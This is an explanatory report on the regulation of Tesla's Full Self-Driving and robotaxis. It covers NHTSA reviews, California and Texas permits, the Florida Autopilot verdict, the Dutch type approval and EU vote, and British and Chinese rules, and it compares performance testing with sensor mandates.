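Anyone can ask NHTSA to investigate a possible defect. On 23 September 2026 the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner linked to three social media videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October and recorded no crashes or injuries. The review covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis from model year 2026.

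NHTSA has not yet found that the allegation is true. It must first decide whether to grant the petition, which would start an investigation. The law gives it 120 days, until 21 January 2027, but the agency often takes longer. NHTSA denies many petitions. In early December it denied one about sudden acceleration, covering an estimated 2.2 million Teslas, because it found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*).

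Three videos can show that speeding happened, but not how often. Speeding is easier to investigate than most driving errors, because the car records its speed and position, and the limit is public. Tesla also could not blame a driver, because nobody was at the wheel. NHTSA could ask Tesla for data on every trip through an active school zone and calculate the share in which the car exceeded the limit.

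### Marketing as a safety question

NHTSA's July letter also lists 15 statements by Tesla or Musk about FSD. For each one, Tesla must say whether the statement matches what the system was designed to do and what the system has done in tests or on the road. Tesla must also say whether the statement implies more automation than the car has, and whether the company plans to correct it.

Several of the statements concern what drivers may do while the car drives. When a user asked whether he could text while using a certain version, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans back until the steering wheel is out of reach, and says he could take a nap. Tesla promises on its website that FSD "Drives for You", but states in smaller print at the bottom of the page that it needs active supervision.

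The agency has no general power to police advertising, but it asks about these statements because they may affect how closely drivers watch the road. In the same letter, it asks Tesla which activities and hand positions are acceptable during FSD driving, and what forms of misuse the company considered when it designed the system. Tesla could hardly argue that it had not expected any misuse it had encouraged.

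No agency clearly takes responsibility for checking claims about crash rates. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety statistics, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The commission declined to comment and, as of May 2026, had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

### California and Texas

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Companies that test must report their mileage and how often a person had to take over. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine.

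Waymo has completed all these steps. Tesla has long held the permit for testing with a safety driver but reported no autonomous miles under it for several years after 2019. FSD in customers' cars needs no such permit, because California treats a supervised system as driver assistance. Tesla's "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area is legally closer to a chauffeur company. Reuters found that in May 2026 it ran under a state permit that requires a human driver. The same cars and much the same software could therefore carry passengers with an empty driver's seat in Austin but not in San Francisco.

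Texas opened its roads to driverless cars in 2017 and barred cities from making their own rules for them. The state required little more than insurance, registration, a data recorder, and a car able to obey traffic laws. Since May 2026, a 2025 law has also required companies that operate commercially without a driver to get authorisation from the Texas DMV. The company declares that its cars meet the earlier conditions and can reach a safe state, such as stopping at the roadside, if the system fails. It must also give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the cars. The DMV can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

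Much like NHTSA, Texas thus mostly accepts a company's assurances at the start and relies on its power to intervene later. It doesn't require companies to do supervised testing before driverless testing. This helps explain why Tesla launched in Austin, but it also makes Tesla's presence there weaker evidence of safety than a Californian deployment permit would be. Texas also requires vehicles to meet the federal standards, so if NHTSA found that the Cybercab breaks them, Tesla's Texas authorisation could be at risk too.

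Neither state specifies which sensors a company must use. California's process could still be harder for a camera-only car, because the developer would have to convince officials that the car can handle glare and fog within its operational design domain.

### California's ruling on Tesla's marketing

The California DMV also licenses carmakers and dealers, and in 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading customers about its driver assistance. An administrative judge agreed in December 2025. According to Sina, the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" plainly false. The judge did not find "Autopilot" false in the same direct way, but considered it part of a pattern of deliberately vague wording that misled customers. The judge rejected Tesla's argument that nobody had shown harm to a customer, because the state can act against false advertising without waiting for harm.

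The ruling provided for a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California, but the state put this on hold to give the company time to change its marketing. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend them. By then Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and was labelling FSD as "Supervised".

The threat got Tesla to change its wording within about two months, since California is one of its most important markets. But the case was only about that wording, so the judge did not have to decide how well the software drives, and Tesla did not have to change the software.

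### The Florida verdict

Courts can make a company pay for a crash that no regulator has acted on. The most important verdict so far concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A man driving a Model S with Autopilot on dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

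Tesla blamed the driver, who had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs did not deny that he was at fault, and he had already settled with them. They argued that Tesla shared the blame because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and exaggerated what the system could do.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which only Tesla has to pay, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The trial judge later upheld the verdict. Tesla has appealed, and Sina's account from September 2026 mentions no decision.

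The verdict matters because of how the jury treated supervision. Tesla usually argues that the driver is responsible for a Level 2 car at all times. The jury agreed that the driver was mostly responsible, but still held Tesla partly liable for a design that made his mistake more likely. The verdict is not evidence against camera-only driving, because the car was built in 2019, when the Model S still had radar and Autopilot was much simpler than today's FSD.

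The trial also brought out crash data that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Tesla said it could not find the data, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Such trials are slow and rare. More than six years passed between the Florida crash and the verdict, and Tesla has settled several similar cases on secret terms, including the suit over the pedestrian's death in Arizona.

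A federal court in California has allowed a class action against Tesla by people who bought FSD between October 2016 and August 2024. The buyers, one of whom paid $8,000 in 2017, say Tesla sold them a self-driving capability that did not exist.

### Acting after the fact

The American approach lets companies try designs that a regulator might have ruled out. If NHTSA had written a sensor rule in 2016, it would probably have required lidar, which was then expensive, and no one would have learned how well cars can drive with cameras alone. The approach also suits software that changes every few weeks, because the agency can judge the current version by how it drives on the road, without having to approve each update in advance.

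NHTSA can act before anyone is hurt, but it has to notice the fault first, so critics who say that action comes only after injuries are partly right. In 2016 the agency stated that it need not wait for deaths or injuries before treating faulty software in an automated vehicle as a defect. Waymo recalled its software over illegal passing of school buses although its cars had hit no children, and NHTSA opened the Cybercab inquiry on the first day of service. Illegal passing is easy to see, and school buses carry cameras, but a car's failure to detect pedestrians in low sun may go unnoticed until it hits someone.

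Even then, the process is slow. The Arizona pedestrian died in November 2023, and three years later NHTSA has not decided whether the visibility problem is a defect. Owners have kept using FSD. The delay spares Tesla a restriction that may prove unnecessary, but if the agency does find a defect, drivers and other road users will have been exposed to the risk for years.

Deaths are too rare in small driverless fleets to guide a regulator that judges systems by their results. NHTSA therefore has to rely on near misses, traffic violations and minor crashes, and most of those records belong to the company operating the fleet.

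The agency can demand such records once it has opened a case. In July it told Tesla to supply its cars' total mileage for each month since July 2024, divided between FSD, other assistance features and manual driving. It could use these figures to calculate crash rates that outsiders can only estimate. But it has to know what to ask for, and it often depends on the company to search its own data and decide which incidents are relevant.

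The public can check much less than NHTSA can, because Tesla keeps much of what it tells the agency confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since competitors could learn from engineering documents. But they would gain little from monthly mileage or the legal reasoning for omitting a brake pedal, and outsiders need to be able to spot mistakes when companies certify their own vehicles.

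## Approval before sale in Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, Britain and China, an authority must approve a vehicle or function before the carmaker can sell it. This is called type approval, and it differs from the system in the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars. The carmaker supplies documents and test cars, and the authority or a laboratory it appoints checks them against the rules. After approval, the carmaker may build any number of cars of that type.

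A European carmaker has to show that a function meets the rules before customers can use it, whereas in the United States NHTSA has to show that a function already on the road is unreasonably dangerous. American customers began using FSD in 2020, but Europeans had to wait until April 2026. The wait kept any faults in FSD, and any safety benefits, off European roads. A European carmaker also has to involve the approval authority when a software update changes something the authority approved.

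### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Most European vehicle rules come from a United Nations forum. About 60 countries apply its regulations, but the United States and China do not. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that both steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

The maker must document what the system does, where it works and how it recognises its limits. The maker must also analyse hazards, including those that arise when nothing is broken, and show how it manages safety after release. Auditors examine this documentation, which resembles a safety case. Testers then drive the car on a track, in situations such as approaching a stationary vehicle, and on public roads.

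The car must monitor whether the driver is looking at the road and able to steer. It must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h covers 139 metres. If the driver ignores increasingly urgent warnings, the car must stop. After release, the maker must report dangerous events and submit a yearly summary. It must not describe the system in a way that misleads drivers.

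The regulation does not require radar or lidar. It first required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but a 2025 amendment allows them to let go on motorways. BMW Group obtained approval for its iX3 under the regulation and plans to offer hands-free motorway driving in more models and countries.

### Why Tesla needed exemptions

Tesla's system does more than Regulation 171 allows. In its *Article 39* dossier, Tesla argues that a network trained on human driving does not fit rules written for predictable, separately programmed functions. It asked for five exemptions, which would let the car:

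- start manoeuvres on motorways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver
- do the same on all other roads
- start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention
- corner harder than the regulation's limit
- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic.

The third exemption is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the driver is the safeguard. Tesla supports it with data on 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had issued an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, but that is still almost 13 million.

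Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One country can then issue a provisional approval, which is valid only there until the other member states vote. Ford used this article for its hands-free motorway system, BlueCruise.

### What the Dutch authority tested

Tesla applied to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. According to Electrek (2026), the test programme covered 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and over 13,000 rides with customers on board. Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

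Much of this evidence came from Tesla, but the RDW also did its own tests. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. The RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW statisticians reviewed the analysis. They compared European test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it.

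The European mileage was too small to measure a crash rate. Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. At the rates Tesla gives for manual driving in North America, human drivers would average about 0.4 major and 1.1 minor collisions over that distance. A system no safer than a human driver would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of having no minor collisions. The drivers were also professionals, who probably intervened sooner than customers would.

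Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities provide more information about everyday driving. They included over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77.

Driving since the approval provides more evidence about crashes. By the June statement, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". By Tesla's figures, its cars have about five major collisions over that distance when driven by hand on European highways, so having none with FSD would be unlikely to be luck. However, the RDW does not explain which incidents it considers relevant, and drivers chose when to use the system.

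### The conditions, and the American version

The approval covers cars with Tesla's Hardware 4. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to steer at once. If they are repeatedly inattentive, the car temporarily disables the system. The RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

In its April announcement, the RDW stressed that a car with FSD "is not self-driving". It also said the European software differs from the American version and the two are not comparable. Critics therefore cannot assume that the European version has every fault NHTSA is investigating. Tesla's American crash statistics may not apply in Europe either, as EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) points out. Many of the figures in Tesla's dossier nevertheless come from North America, including those on attention warnings, which came from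 a different driver-monitoring system.

The RDW has also softened its main safety claim. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" and credited its strict driver monitoring. In June it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. Neither statement compares a camera-only system with one that has lidar, or with software driving alone.

### What other authorities and safety groups object to

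Finland's transport agency published an unusually detailed assessment that was positive overall (Traficom, 2026). The agency found that the system often makes safer decisions than a person, but it was less sure that drivers could correct the system's mistakes. A driver whose hands are in their lap must first grip a wheel that may already be turning, and the wheel in some Teslas has an unusual shape that makes it harder to grip.

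Traficom also worried about overtaking on two-lane roads with bends and hills, where a camera-based system needs a clear view. If a Tesla at 100 km/h takes eight seconds to pass a slower car while another vehicle approaches, also at 100 km/h, the Tesla and the oncoming vehicle approach each other at 56 metres a second, so the road must be clear for about 450 metres. Tesla's estimated range for detecting other vehicles is about 250 metres. Longer-range sensors could help on a straight road, but no sensor on the car can detect a vehicle hidden behind a hill.

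The most widely shared objection was that drivers could let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla argued that the car might otherwise drive too slowly when it misread a sign or when other traffic was faster. But a car needs about 41 metres to stop from 75 km/h, almost twice as far as from 50 km/h.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, disputes that the system makes roads safer. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* states that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC asks whether the RDW tested the system in other member states and how it knows that the system is equally safe on their roads. Tesla tested in eight countries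 but drove less than 800,000 miles across all of them, so it must have little data for any one country.

The reliability of Tesla's evidence is also in dispute. ETSC cites a Reuters report from June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. The RDW responds that it validated the data and did not rely on the manufacturer alone.

### The vote in Brussels

Other countries can recognise the Dutch approval before the EU decides and without repeating the tests (The Next Web, *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*). Lithuania did so in May, and Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reported Finland's approval on 11 November. By early December, 12 member states had recognised it, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

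An EU-wide decision needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population, so Tesla had good reason to meet their demands. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that the German transport ministry backed approval in October, after agreeing with Tesla that cars could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%.

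The RDW approved that change on 3 November. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, made attention warnings appear earlier, and required drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. European regulators obtained changes to the product itself within months, whereas California's case over Tesla's marketing changed only the wording.

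The committee of member states discussed the system in May without voting, and a vote expected in October was postponed to 15 December. France, once among the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Jakobi reports that the European Commission, in a letter, still calls for technical changes before EU-wide approval. If the member states reject the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

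According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a yes vote would also oblige the Commission to propose amending Regulation 171. Traficom expects the amendment to take about two years, after which all manufacturers could use the technology. ETSC objects to leaving such an important decision to a committee that meets in private and has no formal procedure for hearing outsiders.

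### The sealed file

The RDW has not published the safety review behind its approval. Popa reports that the RDW sealed the review at Tesla's request. The RDW says that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information and that it is as open as the law allows.

Tesla has published a long dossier of its own statistics, so outsiders can check some of the company's reasoning. They cannot check the authority's reasoning, including how often the car failed in the RDW's 1,000 test runs and why the RDW considered each exemption as safe as the rule it replaced. Type approval requires proof before sale, but the public still has to trust the authority's judgment of that proof. Publishing failure counts would reveal little about how the software works.

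### Rules for cars without a driver

The Dutch approval would not let Tesla run robotaxis in Europe, because it requires a driver to supervise the system. The EU has had separate rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these rules allow only small series, which for passenger cars has meant a limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the main forum for a vote in June. If the forum adopted it then, it could take effect in early 2027. Traficom thinks driverless cars could be on Finnish roads from 2028.

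The draft requires a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it does not prescribe sensors. The maker must submit a safety case, and the authority assesses whether the evidence supports the claims. Auditors separately examine the maker's safety management, meaning how it finds hazards, approves software changes and learns from incidents. The authority also tests the car on a track and on public roads. Makers may use simulation as evidence if they show that its results are credible. After release, they must keep monitoring the system and reporting on it.

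### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government plans to put it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. It requires safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The Act also creates independent incident investigators and makes it an offence to market a car misleadingly as self-driving.

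A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles, and a quarter of those crashes involve drink, drugs, tiredness or a phone. Drivers without these faults might have about 1.5. A system with 1.8 would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the careful and competent standard.

The standard does not require a car to see better than a person. A camera-only car could meet it by slowing down when dazzled by the sun, as a careful driver would, but would fail if it did not notice the glare and kept its speed.

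The British government brought forward a permit scheme so that small driverless taxi and bus services could begin from spring 2026, before the full system is ready. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Wayve and Uber's London service still had drivers on board when it opened in September. Waymo has also announced plans for a London service.

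Wayve's approach fits the Act well because the company can use different sensors for different customers. Nissan, for example, plans to combine Wayve's software with lidar in its next driver-assistance system. Wayve can therefore pursue learned driving without proving to regulators that cameras alone are enough. But each combination of car, sensors and software may need its own evidence, since a network that drives one car model safely may do worse with another model's cameras.

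### China's rules for driver assistance

China tightened its control of driver assistance after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at motorway roadworks in March 2025, killing three people. The car had been driving with assistance until seconds before it hit a barrier. This version of the SU7 had cameras and radar but no lidar. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers.

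In September 2025 the ministry published draft mandatory safety requirements for supervised systems, intended to apply to new models from 2027. They cover both simple lane-keeping and systems that follow a route through a city. Like Regulation 171, they combine a review of documents with track and road tests, and they require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

The draft does not name lidar, but a test can still favour it. For example, lidar can detect a stationary obstacle on an unlit motorway without headlights. Its advantage in the same test would be much smaller in daylight. A camera-only car could still pass at night with good cameras and headlights, or by driving more slowly where the rules allow it.

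Tesla began sending its assisted-driving software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, and Musk expected full approval that month, according to Claims Journal. China's data rules have also been an obstacle, because Tesla's software learns from video and the rules restrict sending recordings abroad. Musk said in early 2025 that Tesla had instead used publicly available internet videos of Chinese roads.

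### Testing performance or naming a sensor

The UN, British and Chinese rules described here, like the American ones, mostly set requirements for what a car can do and let its maker choose the sensors. None requires lidar. A performance rule lets a company replace an expensive sensor with better software, and it also covers faults that no sensor would fix, such as misreading a school bus.

The weakness of approval before sale is that authorities can test only a small sample of what happens on the road. Even if a car passes every one of a few dozen track runs, its true failure rate could still be several per cent. A maker that knows the scenarios can also train its software to pass them. Authorities therefore rely on documents and mileage data to assess rare failures, and much of this evidence comes from the maker.

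A rule requiring lidar would be easy to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a car has it. Lidar would also give the car a second source of information in darkness and glare, and nobody would first have to prove how often cameras fail. But the rule could not ensure that the software used that information well. The Teslas that hit lorry trailers in Florida, for example, crashed even though they had radar as well as cameras.

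Such a rule can also outlast its purpose, as the American requirement for a foot brake has. A lidar requirement might exclude a camera-only car that had become safe enough, or a car with a new sensor that worked better than lidar.

Regulators could instead set demanding tests for the conditions in which cameras are weakest. A rule might require that, at night and against a low sun, a car either detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at its full stopping distance or slow down in time. Regulators could vary the scenarios without notice and publish the failure rates. Makers could pass with cameras alone if the cameras were good enough; otherwise, they would have a reason to add radar or lidar.
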